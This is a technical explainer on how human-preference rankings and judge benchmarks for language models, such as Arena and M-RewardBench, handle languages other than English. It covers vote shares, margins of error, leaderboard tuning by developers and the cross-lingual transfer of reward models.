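# Human-preference benchmarks beyond English: what English-heavy evaluations miss, and how to cover other languages and specialist fields

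## How preference evaluations work and how the mix of questions shapes the ranking

Human-preference evaluation ranks AI models by asking people which of two or more answers they prefer. It suits large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because much of what people ask them has no single correct answer. A cover letter or a piece of advice can be good in many ways, and people find it easier to pick the better of two than to score either one. A statistical model then turns many of these choices into a ranking. The best-known rankings have mostly used non-specialist questions and answers in English, judged by English-speaking non-specialists. Whether a ranking holds for someone who writes in Hindi, or for a cardiologist, depends on the questions, answers and voters behind it.

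### Prompts, answers, judges and aggregation

Every preference evaluation has four parts: the prompts (the requests put to the models), the answers, the judges who compare them, and the method for combining their judgements into a ranking. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website that has all four. On this type of site, called an arena, a visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor picks one, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and a statistical fit to all the votes gives each model a score.

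The mix of prompts depends on who uses the site. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted 135,634 votes from the same site by subject and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned software development. More than a thousand prompts were just greetings such as "hi there". Users still picked a winner in 79% of those, which suggests some votes carry very little information.

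English-heavy training data influences the answers that models give. Developers tune models on collections of preferred and rejected answers, and *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that most of the open collections it examined are 96–99% English. One exception had about 12% in other languages, mainly French and German. Anything a model learns from such data about tone, length and layout comes almost entirely from English examples.

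Judges can be people or programs. A reward model is a model trained on preference data to give an answer a numerical score; an LLM judge is a general language model prompted to compare answers. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested one reward model that picked the better answer in 90.4% of English cases but only 69.6% of the same cases translated into Chinese. Reward models trained on English data beat those trained on machine translations of it into the target language, by 3 to 4% on average across four languages. On ordinary chat in Chinese, however, one English-trained model scored 54.7%, where chance is 50%, while its Chinese-trained counterpart scored 68.7%. The English-trained model made up the difference on reasoning problems. These were small models from 2024, but the difference between chat and reasoning matters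 here because preferences count most in chat.

A model's score is a kind of average over votes, so English gets most of the weight simply because it has most of the votes.

### Live votes, stored votes and tests of the judges

A live arena collects fresh prompts and can add new models at any time, but nobody controls the mix of questions. Its ranking can shift because different people are using it, even when the models stay the same.

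Other researchers collect human judgements once and publish them as a fixed set. HelpSteer3-Preference, which supplied some of the training data for *mR3* (2025), holds about 40,000 human-judged pairs in 13 languages. Anyone can re-analyse such a set by language or subject, but it excludes models released later until someone pays for more judgements.

A judge benchmark tests the judge instead of the models that write the answers. Each item has a prompt and two or more answers, one of them marked as better. The usual score is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the marked answer, and guessing scores 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) sets one right answer among three wrong ones in most of its test, so guessing scores 25% there, and a score of 60% is much better than the same score on pairs.

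How a benchmark marks answers also matters. Malik and colleagues mostly mark them by correctness or compliance with instructions, to avoid building anyone's tastes into the test, while other benchmarks use human votes. The two methods are related but not equivalent. When Jung and colleagues looked at mathematics questions where one answer was right and the other wrong, users had voted for the right one only 74% of the time.

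Where people do the judging, the natural check is whether they agree with each other. Raw agreement flatters them when one option usually wins, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two raters who agree on 80% of pairs, where chance alone would give 50%, have a κ of 0.6.

Correcting for chance agreement can change the results considerably. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge a sample of battles and found that the crowd agreed with these experts 73–83% of the time, which they took as evidence that the votes were good. But one side in every battle was GPT-4-Turbo, much the stronger model. Against Llama-2-13b, the crowd favoured it 81.2% of the time and the first expert 89.4%. Two people voting at those rates without reading anything would agree on about 75% of battles. The crowd and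 the expert actually agreed on 72.8%, so κ is about zero. Across all four crowd–expert comparisons, κ ranges from roughly zero to 0.4, while the two experts reach about 0.5 with each other on the Llama battles. This calculation is rough and ignores ties, but the raw percentages are weaker evidence for crowd voting than they appear.

### From votes to scores

Most preference rankings rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength βi and sets the probability that it beats model j at

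P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βi − βj)))

Two language models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a difference of 0.2 gives the stronger one about a 55% chance. Fitting the statistical model finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Two language models that were never compared directly can still be ranked through opponents they share. Ties need an extra rule. One common choice counts a tie as half a win for each side, while *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) adds a separate term for how often people decline to choose.

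Only differences in strength matter, so the scale needs an anchor. Chatbot Arena, as *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) records, pinned one model at 1,114 points. The points come from chess. On the Elo scale, as Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, describe it, a gap of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, or a win rate of 91%. The conversion is

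points = 400 × log10(win rate / (1 − win rate))

so a 55% win rate is worth about 35 points and a 60% win rate about 70. A model that leads by 35 points still loses 45 comparisons in every 100.

The formula gives each model a single strength. It assumes that all voters, whatever their language or subject, share one ranking and deviate from it only by chance. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, point out that a single fit therefore treats real differences between users as noise. Chiang and colleagues reweight their votes to even out how often each pair of models met, but this does not change the balance of languages.

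Researchers often use Kendall's tau to measure how far two rankings differ. It is the number of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. With four models there are six pairs, so swapping two neighbours gives (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Tau can be high even when the order changes at the top, where most readers look. When *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) recomputed a leaderboard with different weights, tau stayed at 0.79 or more for every rule that combined its main measures, but the order of the first three models depended on the weights.

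### A worked example

In an invented example, model A beats model B in 55% of English comparisons and 35% of comparisons in all other languages. If s is the English share of comparisons, A's overall win rate is 0.55s + 0.35(1 − s).

| English share of votes | A's overall win rate | A's lead in Elo-like points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55% | +35 |
| 80% | 51% | +7 |
| 75% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 45% | −35 |
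| 0% | 35% | −108 |

A leads when 80% of the votes are in English and trails when 50% are, with the order flipping at 75%, even though the models and the voters' preferences stay the same. Real vote collections have fallen on both sides of 75%. English made up 77% of Chatbot Arena's votes up to January 2024, by Chiang and colleagues' count, and 52% of the 2025 release that *mR3* drew on. Someone who writes in another language and trusts the ranking from the 80% English mix would choose A, which loses 65% of the time among voters who don't write in English. Collecting more votes in the same proportions wouldn't fix this, because it would only narrow the margin of error around A's overall win rate of 51%.

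Accuracy tests have the same problem. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared pairs of models with nearly equal total scores, with a median difference of 1.24 percentage points, and found typical gaps of 4 to 5 points within individual categories.

Even with the right shares, the winner can depend on whether we average votes or points. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time with four-fifths of users and 15% of the time with the rest. Pooling the votes gives A 51%. In points, A is 70 ahead with the large group and about 301 behind with the small one, an average of 4 behind. A therefore wins on votes, but B wins on average points, which reflect how strong each group's preference is. Earlier work that Aiyer and Shao build on shows that with one vote per user, the average in points can be impossible to estimate, however many users vote. Aiyer and Shao prove that the same user has to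 compare the same two models on the same task several times, and that the number of repeats needed grows only logarithmically as the models get closer. Arenas rarely have such data; Chatbot Arena's first 240,000 votes came from about 90,000 people.

Another response is to stop ranking models by what the average user prefers. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) borrow a condition from voting theory called local stability. It requires, roughly, that no sizeable group of users prefers some lower-placed model to every model at the top. They find that the standard Bradley–Terry ranking of Arena's votes can fail this condition.

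### Language, population and topic

The phrase "English-dominant" conflates the language of the text, the people who vote and the subjects they ask about. An engineer in Bengaluru who asks in English about a Python error adds English text and a programming topic, but not an American or British voter. If a researcher translates a question about US tax forms into Hindi, the language changes but the topic stays American.

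Rankings vary with the population of raters even when everyone writes in English. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, who talked with 21 models and rated the answers in late 2023. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and another ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia. These differences are suggestive at best, because even samples of 100 people produced noisy rankings. Region was also partly confounded with topic, since Americans asked about abortion more often than participants anywhere else.

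Petrova and colleagues have much firmer numbers from a narrower population. They had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models. A model's rank shifted on average by 2.8 places between age groups, 1.5 between political affiliations and 1.3 between ethnic groups. One Mistral model came second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those over 55. The study weights its groups to match census figures, so the overall ranking at least describes a known population. Some models also keep their lead when the voters change. Gemini 2.5 Pro was first overall with a probability of 95.6%, and it also led in the older groups.

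Topic can matter as much. Jung and colleagues compared each subject's ranking with the overall one using Spearman's correlation, which, like Kendall's tau, equals 1 when two rankings have the same order. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance, so little is lost by using the overall ranking for that subject, but it was 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that, after accounting for prompt category, the remaining general preferences have wide confidence intervals for most of the ten models it ranks.

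The effect of language is the hardest to isolate in arena data, because voters and questions usually change along with the language. Moondra and colleagues fitted separate rankings to about 89,000 decisive Arena votes in 116 languages and found that the global top five sat, on average, 5 to 14 places away from their positions in the rankings for single language families. Grok-4 came last of 52 models in the family that includes Arabic and Hausa. Some of this is surely noise, since the study ranks groups with as few as 50 votes. The data also carry no voter identities, so they can't show whether Grok-4 fell because of Arabic text, Arabic-speaking voters or the things those voters asked about. Separating these explanations requires parallel data, meaning the same prompts and answers in several languages. Hong and colleagues' drop from 90.4% to 69.6% comes from such a comparison, which leaves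 the language itself and the quality of the translation as possible explanations.

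## Arena: how much of it is English and what that means for its ranking

The best-known preference ranking comes from Arena, a website that opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena. Its founders were mostly researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and the company Arena Intelligence now runs it. Chiang and colleagues reported that it had 4,700 votes about a week after the launch. On 22 November 2026, the main text leaderboard was based on 9,241,799 votes about 427 models (Arena, 2026).

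### The language mix since 2023

Arena began as a mostly English site. Chiang and colleagues found that 77% of votes up to January 2024 were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. The data covered 149 languages, so most had very few votes. Even one of the better-covered languages, at just under 2%, had fewer than 5,000. Since each vote compares two models and the site had about 50, that is an average of fewer than 200 votes per model.

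By mid-2025 the English share had fallen to slightly more than half. LMArena published that figure with a set of about 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, in over 100 languages. The figure covers the redesigned site that opened on 27 May and counts only the first vote in each session, so that someone who votes many times doesn't count more than others. The leaderboard also counts later votes, which make up about 30% of the total, so its mix of languages may be slightly different.

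The votes from Arena's first months, which were mostly in English, now hardly affect its ranking. Even if Arena still uses all 243,000 of them, they would make up less than 3% of the November 2026 total.

Russian made up less than 2% of Arena's votes at the start of 2024. By December 2025 its share was about 9%, based on the counts in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025). Arena (2026) lists 1,006,195 votes on its Russian leaderboard, or 11% of the overall count on the same day. Russian supplied roughly 13% of the votes added between those two counts.

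Search Arena, a separate tab on the same site for models that can search the web, had a similar mix of languages. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes 24,069 conversations from seven weeks in spring 2025. English made up 58.3%, Russian 11.8% and Chinese 7.0%. More than 11% of the prompts used more than one language, which a single language label per conversation would hide. The set covers about 70 languages, but only 30 of them have at least ten conversations. Its 11,650 users were in 136 countries, so many of the English prompts may well have come from people whose first language isn't English.

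### The 2026 audit and its yardstick

In *Whose Facts Count?*, published in September 2026, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) criticized Arena's language mix more sharply. They compared the languages of 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats from the team behind Arena, with estimates for the world's internet users. English accounted for 76.3% of the conversations but 25.9% of internet users, while Chinese accounted for 1.8% of the conversations but 19.4% of users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian had one conversation each, although each is the language of an estimated 4 to 5% of internet users. They conclude that Arena ranks models by "what English-speaking early adopters prefer".

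The numbers are reliable as a description of that collection. If the 600 conversations are a random sample, English makes up between 73% and 80% of the whole collection. If Arabic made up 5.2% of it, about 31 of the 600 conversations should have been in Arabic.

This is much weaker evidence about Arena's ranking. LMSYS-Chat-1M dates from 2023 and contains no votes, which is why Chiang and colleagues, whose own group released it, call it unsuitable for direct use in ranking studies. The 76.3% is therefore a second measurement of Arena's language mix in its first year, and it is close to the 77% that Chiang and colleagues had already reported. It is not evidence about the votes of 2025 or 2026, and Zahra and colleagues acknowledge that newer data would be preferable.

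The 25.9% figure is also a doubtful basis for comparison. Zahra and colleagues credit it to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, but their reference list includes no publication from the agency. The nearest entry is Internet World Stats, a statistics website. More importantly, internet users and chatbot users are different populations. Many internet users have never opened a chatbot, and some chatbot users write in English even though they speak another language at home. The right comparison would be with the languages people use with chatbots, and English could easily account for more than 25.9% of that use.

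The audit also scored each prompt for cultural narrowness, but these scores are less informative about Arena. One of the six measures is whether a question can only be answered from English-language archives. All 600 prompts, including the 142 that were not in English, got the same mark on it, so it can't separate narrow prompts from broad ones.

Part of the criticism still holds. Even at half of all prompts, English has about twice the share that Zahra and colleagues give for it among internet users, and Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian were almost absent from the early data. But an imbalance distorts a ranking only if speakers of different languages would rank the models differently. If Indonesian voters agreed with English ones about every pair of models, the missing Indonesian votes would only make the ranking less precise. To find out whether they agree, we need votes broken down by language.

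### The Russian leaderboard compared with the overall one

Arena publishes separate leaderboards for individual languages to address its mix of languages. It also has leaderboards for subjects, occupations and expert-level prompts. Russian is a good test because it has so many votes. The table shows some of the leading models on Arena's overall and Russian leaderboards as of 22 November 2026.

| Model | Overall rank | Points behind leader, overall | Russian rank | Points behind leader, Russian |
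|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 7 | 3 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 | 15 | 2 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 20 | 9 | 41 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 25 | 5 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11 | 29 | 7 | 34 |

The table shows gaps because scores can't be compared across boards. Carbon has 1,549 points in Russian and 1,527 overall, but this doesn't mean it is better at Russian.

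The same model leads the overall and Russian boards, and 13 models appear in both top fifteens. Of the 78 pairs these 13 models form, 13 change order between the boards, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.67. The models are so close together that when Opus 5.5 drops from fifth place to ninth, its expected win rate against Carbon falls only from 47% to 44%. Someone who picked a model for Russian users from the top of the overall board would still have chosen a good one.

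Larger changes in rank appear further down the overall list. Gemini 3 Flash rises from 50th overall to 30th in Russian, and the open model Gemma 4 31B rises from 84th to 56th. Grok 4.1 drops from 69th to 85th, and one of Nvidia's small Nemotron models drops from 226th to 292nd. These changes exaggerate the differences in score, because scores are so close together that a few points can move a model several places. Even the top fifteen models overall are within 34 points of each other.

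Chance is unlikely to explain all of the differences between the Russian and overall rankings. Nearly all of Google's older models rank higher in Russian than they do overall, whereas random errors would push some up and others down. We can't tell from the votes whether the cause is the quality of the models' Russian or the topics that Russian-speaking voters ask about. The overall ranking includes the Russian votes, so the comparison slightly understates the gaps between Russian and the other languages.

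Anyone can repeat this exercise for other languages and dates because Arena has released the full history of its leaderboards, with the category and publication date of every entry.

### What happens when a language has few votes

French is an example of a language board with far fewer votes. The margins of error on three of LMArena's boards in December 2025 were as follows.

| Board | Total votes | Votes for the leading model | Leader's margin of error | Leader's possible ranks |
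|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 4,722,035 | 13,801 | ±7 points | 1 to 2 |
| Russian | 423,561 | 1,562 | ±16 points | 1 to 4 |
| French | 51,497 | 377 | ±33 points | 1 to 23 |

On the French board, an xAI model led a Google model by 7 points. The combined margin of error on that gap is about 46 points, so the board gives almost no information about which of the two models French speakers preferred. Of the 176 models, 23 could have been first. The order also depended on whether the board used style control, a correction for length and formatting. A few days later, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) listed a Baidu model first on the French board without style control, with 179 votes and a possible rank anywhere from 1 to 38.

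More votes would fix this, but margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so halving one takes four times as many. The French leader would need about 8,400 votes to bring its margin down to the ±7 of the overall board. Giving all 176 models that many would take roughly 740,000 French votes, 14 times the number the French board had. French is a major language with active users on the site, and a language with a tenth of its votes would have margins about three times as wide.

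So we can't read much into a difference between a small board and the overall one. A model that is third overall and twentieth in French may be worse in French, or its lower rank there may just be noise. A small board may also seem to agree with the overall one only because it is too noisy to show a real difference.

### What the overall score hides

When a language has a noisy board or none at all, people naturally fall back on the overall score. Suppose a new version of a model is 100 points worse in French and unchanged in every other language. It would win only 36% of French comparisons against a rival it used to tie with. French had about 1.1% of Arena's votes in December 2025, so the model's overall score would fall by about one point, well within the ±7 margin of error. The French board might not show the drop clearly either, since a model with 377 votes there has a margin of ±33 and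 comparing two versions involves the error in both scores.

Preference rankings also cannot detect a weakness that all models share, however many votes they collect, because scores such as Arena's depend only on differences between models. If every model wrote clumsy Hindi, a Hindi leaderboard would still have a winner, and its scores would look no worse than those on the English board. The raw votes might hint at the problem if Hindi speakers chose "both are bad" more often.

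Shared weaknesses of this kind seem to be common. In December 2026, the multilingual version of EVA-Bench, a benchmark for voice systems, tested six systems in nine languages. Their accuracy was on average 17 points lower than in English. EVA-Bench measures task success, so this is indirect evidence about preference rankings. It also doesn't show that the systems' order changes, since they could all have dropped equally. But for someone deciding whether to offer a voice assistant in another language at all, the size of the drop matters more than the order.

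### Tuning a model to the leaderboard

So far the models have been fixed and only the voters have varied, but developers also change their models to climb the ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) draws its evidence from 2 million Arena battles and 243 models, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of its authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the board, as they disclose.

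"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Arena let a few large companies privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The large companies also received much more data from the site, because developers can collect the prompts and votes from battles that involve their own models. The paper estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third.

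Arena data is useful for training because it can teach a model to give preferred answers to the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard is built from Arena prompts, so the result doesn't show whether the model got better or worse at anything else.

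Private testing has a similar effect even without training on the data. A company that tests 27 candidate models keeps the one current voters like best. If one candidate has much better Vietnamese but slightly weaker English, it will probably lose to the others, and Vietnamese users will never see it.

LMArena responded to part of this in September 2025, when it began to mark some scores as "preliminary". According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the mark applies to models that visitors first tested anonymously, and it stays until enough new votes arrive after the public release. This helps with scores that were high by luck. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including that every result be published permanently so that companies couldn't hide the bad ones.

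The votes Arena decides to count also affect what developers tune their models to. About a third of all votes in November 2026 concerned software and IT, according to Arena (2026). In May 2026 the site began to count votes from visitors who were chatting with a single model and, in 10% of sessions, got two models to compare instead. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* notes that these votes narrow the margins of error and come with longer, harder prompts and more coding. They also favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the earlier answers in the chat, and Arena added corrections for both. Including these votes changed the average used to rank every model, although the change was not about language.

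On Search Arena, Miroyan and colleagues found that people preferred answers with more citations. In a sample of about 800 conversations, citations irrelevant to the claim were associated with nearly as large an increase in preference (coefficient 0.273) as citations that supported it (0.285). This is a correlation, but it gives developers who follow the votes an obvious reason to add more links. The estimate pools all languages, so we don't know whether Russian or Chinese users have the same preference.

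The larger the share of votes in English, the more a developer gains in the ranking by favouring English. If a change gains a model 20 points on English prompts and loses it 20 points on everything else, its overall score rises by about 11 points when 77% of the votes are in English, but by less than one point when 52% are. In the second case, the developer has little reason to make the change. The growth of other languages on Arena has therefore removed much of the incentive to favour English over all of them combined. It has done very little for any single language with a small share of the votes, because a developer can still neglect French almost entirely and lose only a point or two.

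## M-RewardBench: translating an English benchmark into 23 languages

An arena can't rank models in a language until enough people have voted in it, and even French had too few votes in late 2025. One way around the shortage is to translate English prompts and answers that people have already judged and keep the verdicts, which gives every language as many judged pairs as English. *M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) did this for 23 languages. It is a judge benchmark for reward models and LLM judges. Developers use these programs to train and compare chatbots where human raters are scarce, so a judge that fails in Hindi will mislead anyone who relies on it for Hindi.

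### From RewardBench to M-RewardBench

RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, has 2,985 items, each with two answers and a human-checked label showing which is better. The items cover ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Many of the safety items test whether a judge prefers a refusal to a harmful answer, and the reasoning items cover code and mathematics.

Gureja and colleagues translated the prompts and answers with Google Translate. People then reviewed the translations and removed items that had several errors or only made sense in English, such as requests to correct English grammar. They also dropped tasks that machine translation handled badly, including some on Excel functions and software documentation. That left 2,869 items in each language, or 96% of the original: 296 in ordinary chat, 407 in harder chat, 736 in safety and 1,430 in reasoning. The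 reasoning items, which cover code and mathematics, make up half of the benchmark, while chat, where preferences matter most, makes up a quarter.

The 23 languages, none of them low-resource, include Arabic, Hindi, Indonesian, Korean and Turkish. Chinese counts twice, once in simplified characters and once in traditional.

Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish judged a sample of response pairs to check whether the preference labels still held after translation. They agreed with the labels on 84%, 87% and 80% of pairs, respectively. After the team filtered the pairs and revised some labels, agreement rose to 94%, 95% and 98%.

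Some of the rise in agreement in the second set of figures comes from telling annotators what the items were meant to test. Most of the disagreements were in the safety items, where annotators had chosen a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. Gureja and colleagues treated these choices as mistakes, talked to the annotators and then updated the marks to match the items' purpose. We also can't tell how much of the original disagreement was related to language, since English speakers might disagree with the English marks just as often. The team gives no agreement figures for the other 20 languages.

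M-RewardBench also includes a small translation test that doesn't come from RewardBench. Models choose the better of two translations between English and German or Chinese, with 400 pairs for each language. The correct answers come from human translators' scores. GPT-4o picked the better German translation of an English text in 95% of the easy pairs but only 61% of the hard ones.

### What the 2024 tests found

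The drop from English depended mostly on the type of evaluator. LLM judges lost about 3 points on average and 6 at most. Reward models trained to output a score lost more than 8 on average, and the worst lost more than 13. Implicit reward models, which are language models tuned directly on preference pairs, did about as badly. They pick whichever answer the tuning made relatively more probable.

Among the ten best evaluators, the average drop was about 6 points each in ordinary chat, harder chat and safety, but only about 2 in reasoning, perhaps partly because code and equations change little in translation. In ordinary chat, three evaluators accounted for most of the average drop. They lost 10, 20 and 21 points, while the seven LLM judges in the top ten lost fewer than 3 each. In harder chat, some LLM judges also did much worse than in English, and Llama 3.1 70B lost almost 12 points.

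Differences between languages also depended on the evaluator. GPT-4 Turbo's scores ranged from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French. Tülu 2.5 13B, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 75.2% in Portuguese but 56.3% in Hindi, not far above chance. Gureja and colleagues report that the average score across all evaluators was highest in Portuguese, at 68.7%, and lowest in Arabic, at 62.8%. The averages in their full table are slightly higher and Persian is lowest, but the spread is still about 6 points.

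Judges' verdicts on the same item also changed with the language, most often in chat. More accurate judges were not always more consistent across languages. Gemma 2 9B had a higher average score than Llama 3 70B, but Llama's verdicts in other languages matched its English verdicts more often.

Still, evaluators that did well in English usually did well in the other languages too. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.89, so someone who chose an evaluator by its English score would usually have chosen a fairly good one for the other languages.

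Some of the drop may also come from the translations rather than the judges. When Gureja and colleagues repeated the test with translations from NLLB, a weaker system, scores were 1 to 3 points lower. That is nearly as large as the gap between English and the other languages for LLM judges. They didn't try human translations, which might have narrowed the gap further.

### Newer scores and a shrinking gap

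The 2024 scores are now largely out of date. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, May 2026) reported 90.8% on M-RewardBench for the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, compared with 83.5% for GPT-4 Turbo, the best evaluator of 2024. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model with only 8 billion parameters, reached 88.2% even though all its preference data was in English.

They give no matching English scores, so these results don't show how far each model's score drops from English. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (March 2026) measured such drops in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* by testing the same judges on both RewardBench and M-RewardBench. The last row of the table is a judge they trained themselves.

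| Judge | All categories, English | All categories, 23 languages | Harder chat, English | Harder chat, 23 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 85.8% | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.8% | 88.1% | 81.2% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8% | 86.1% | 82.7% | 73.5% |
| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 89.7% | 88.8% | 85.8% | 79.5% |
| DIBJudge-Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 91.4% | 88.1% | 84.8% |

The overall gap has almost closed for most of these judges, but the open models still lose 3 to 9 points in harder chat. For Nemotron, a higher reasoning score in the 23 languages (95.8%, against 89.5% in English) offsets most of that loss in its overall score. I can't easily explain why a judge would be better at checking code and mathematics in translation, so I would not rely heavily on any single category's score.

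Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Three teams have tested GPT-4o on translated copies of RewardBench.

| Test | English | Italian | Korean | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 86.7% | 78.6% | 75.2% | 72.1% |
| Gureja and colleagues | – | 81.3% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 86.0% | 87.8% | 85.5% | 86.5% |

Depending on the paper, GPT-4o loses either almost 15 points in Chinese or none. Hong and colleagues made their own translations, which may explain part of the difference. But the other two teams used the same benchmark and still differ by almost 7 points in Chinese. They may have used different versions of GPT-4o, different prompts or different ways of averaging. The CroCo paper copied its older scores from Gureja and colleagues, so the rise from 83.5% to 90.8% since 2024 could be partly due to differences in procedure.

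There may not be much room for improvement either. A judge that scores 91% agrees with the benchmark's marks more often than the native speakers did before the team revised the items. Further gains could come from judges learning the benchmark's conventions, such as when a refusal counts as the better response, rather than what Hindi or Spanish speakers prefer.

### What translation buys and what it leaves out

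The main benefit of translation is that every language has the same items, so a lower score in Hindi can't come from Hindi speakers asking harder questions, as it could on an arena. MM-Eval, another multilingual judge benchmark from 2024, lacks this advantage because its items differ between languages.

Parallel items also make comparisons between languages more precise. Suppose a judge gets 200 of the 2,869 items right in English but wrong in Hindi, and 100 right in Hindi but wrong in English. Its Hindi score is then 3.5 points lower (100/2,869). Only the 300 items that changed contribute to the uncertainty, so the margin of error for the difference is about 1.2 points. With two unrelated sets of the same size and a judge that is right about 80% of the time, the margin would be about 2.1 points.

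Translation also saves money, because nearly all of M-RewardBench's almost 67,000 pairs reuse verdicts that people had already given in English. The large total can give a false sense of precision, since the 23 translations of each question aren't independent. Ordinary chat has only 296 items, so a judge's score of 80% in one language has a margin of error of about 4.6 points.

Translation can't add anything missing from the English original. A question about Indian ration cards will not appear in the Hindi version unless someone asked it in English first. A correct answer can also become wrong for a reader in another country. Telling someone to call 911 for an ambulance is good advice in Chicago but bad advice in Delhi, however well it reads in Hindi. The same system also translated both answers in each pair, so a judge never has to choose between natural and stilted Hindi, which could be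 the most obvious difference to a user comparing two chatbots.

### How a correct mark becomes wrong

One of the items that Gureja and colleagues removed is a request for two rhymes for "moon". The better answer is "Soon, Loon", and the worse one is "Clone, June, Nore, Tune", which has too many words, not all of which rhyme.

In a literal German translation, the prompt would be to give two rhymes for "Mond". The answer marked as better would become "Bald, Seetaucher", and neither word sounds like "Mond". The answer marked as worse would become something like "Klon, Juni, Nore, Melodie", and "Klon" at least comes close to a rhyme. Each word is translated correctly, but the ranking of the answers no longer makes sense. A judge that understood German well might prefer the second answer, and the benchmark would count this as an error.

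Reviewers can easily spot a problem with rhymes, but it is much harder to notice that a joke has gone flat or that a polite refusal now sounds rude. In a check of 50 items with native or expert speakers of Indonesian and Spanish, Gureja and colleagues found more cases where a speaker preferred the answer that the English label had rejected. One of their Indonesian examples is a question about the effects of deliberately taking many sleeping pills. One answer refuses to discuss it, and the other warns of serious harm and death. People could reasonably disagree about that pair in any language, so it isn't clear evidence of a cultural difference. But a benchmark that reuses its English labels can't represent such a difference if there is one.

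### Do English preferences carry over?

These omissions would matter less if a judge trained on English preferences worked just as well in other languages. The best evidence that it does comes from Hong and colleagues, who compared reward models trained on English data with ones trained on translated data.

They took 86,000 preference pairs from five English datasets and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained reward models on the English originals and on each translation, starting from two small multilingual language models, and tested them on translated copies of RewardBench. In all eight comparisons, the reward model trained on English had a higher average than the one trained on the test language, by between 2.6 and 6.0 points. Most of its advantage in Korean and Chinese came from reasoning, where it led by as much as 27 points.

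Hong and colleagues think this happens because English training disturbs the underlying model less. They compared the models' internal representations of the same text in five languages. Training on English kept the representations closest to those of the original model, while training on Korean made them most similar across the five languages, which may have erased useful distinctions.

The English-trained reward models were also useful for training a chatbot. Hong and colleagues used them to pick the best and worst of four answers to each prompt, then trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on those choices. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose by up to 11.8 points in the target languages. Using a reward model trained in the target language instead added at most 1.5 points.

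The CroCo paper found something similar with newer models. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott used Skywork's English-trained reward model to rank answers in several European languages, then trained two chatbots on the results. The trained versions beat the originals in 28 of 30 comparisons, which relied on two LLM judges. One judge was from the same Qwen family as the reward model, and margins were mostly smaller with the other. The paper includes no human ratings and no languages from outside Europe, so it doesn't show whether Hindi speakers, for example, would notice an improvement.

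Together, these studies make a good case that developers can get a useful judge without new preference data in every language. A team with no budget for Korean raters would probably do better with a strong English-trained reward model than with a machine-translated training set. This works only if the underlying model already handles the language well, as the models in both studies did.

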